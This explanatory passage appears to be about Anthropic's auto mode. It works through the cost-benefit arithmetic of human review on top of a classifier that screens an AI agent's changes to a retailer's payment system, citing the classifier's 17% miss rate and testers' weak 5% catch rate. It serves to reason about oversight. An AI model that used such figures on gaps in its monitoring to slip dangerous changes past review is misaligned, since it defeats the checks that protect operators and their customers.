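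Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems. This is consistent with using auto mode elsewhere, because another check is worth more when a mistake costs more. Suppose one in 1,000 changes to the retailer's payment system is dangerous, each dangerous one costs $500,000, and the classifier misses 17% of them. The expected loss is then $85 per change. If an engineer can catch half of what the classifier misses, a ten-minute review that costs $20 prevents an average of $42.50 in losses, leaving aside wrongful rejections. If a dangerous change costs only $5,000, the same $20 review prevents about 43 cents in losses.

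The review is worth the money only if it is careful. An engineer who caught only 5% of the missed changes, as the testers did, would save $4.25 for every $20 spent, even with $500,000 at stake. The retailer could require approval for changes to the payment system and let auto mode handle routine work, so that the engineer sees a few important requests a day and has time to examine them.
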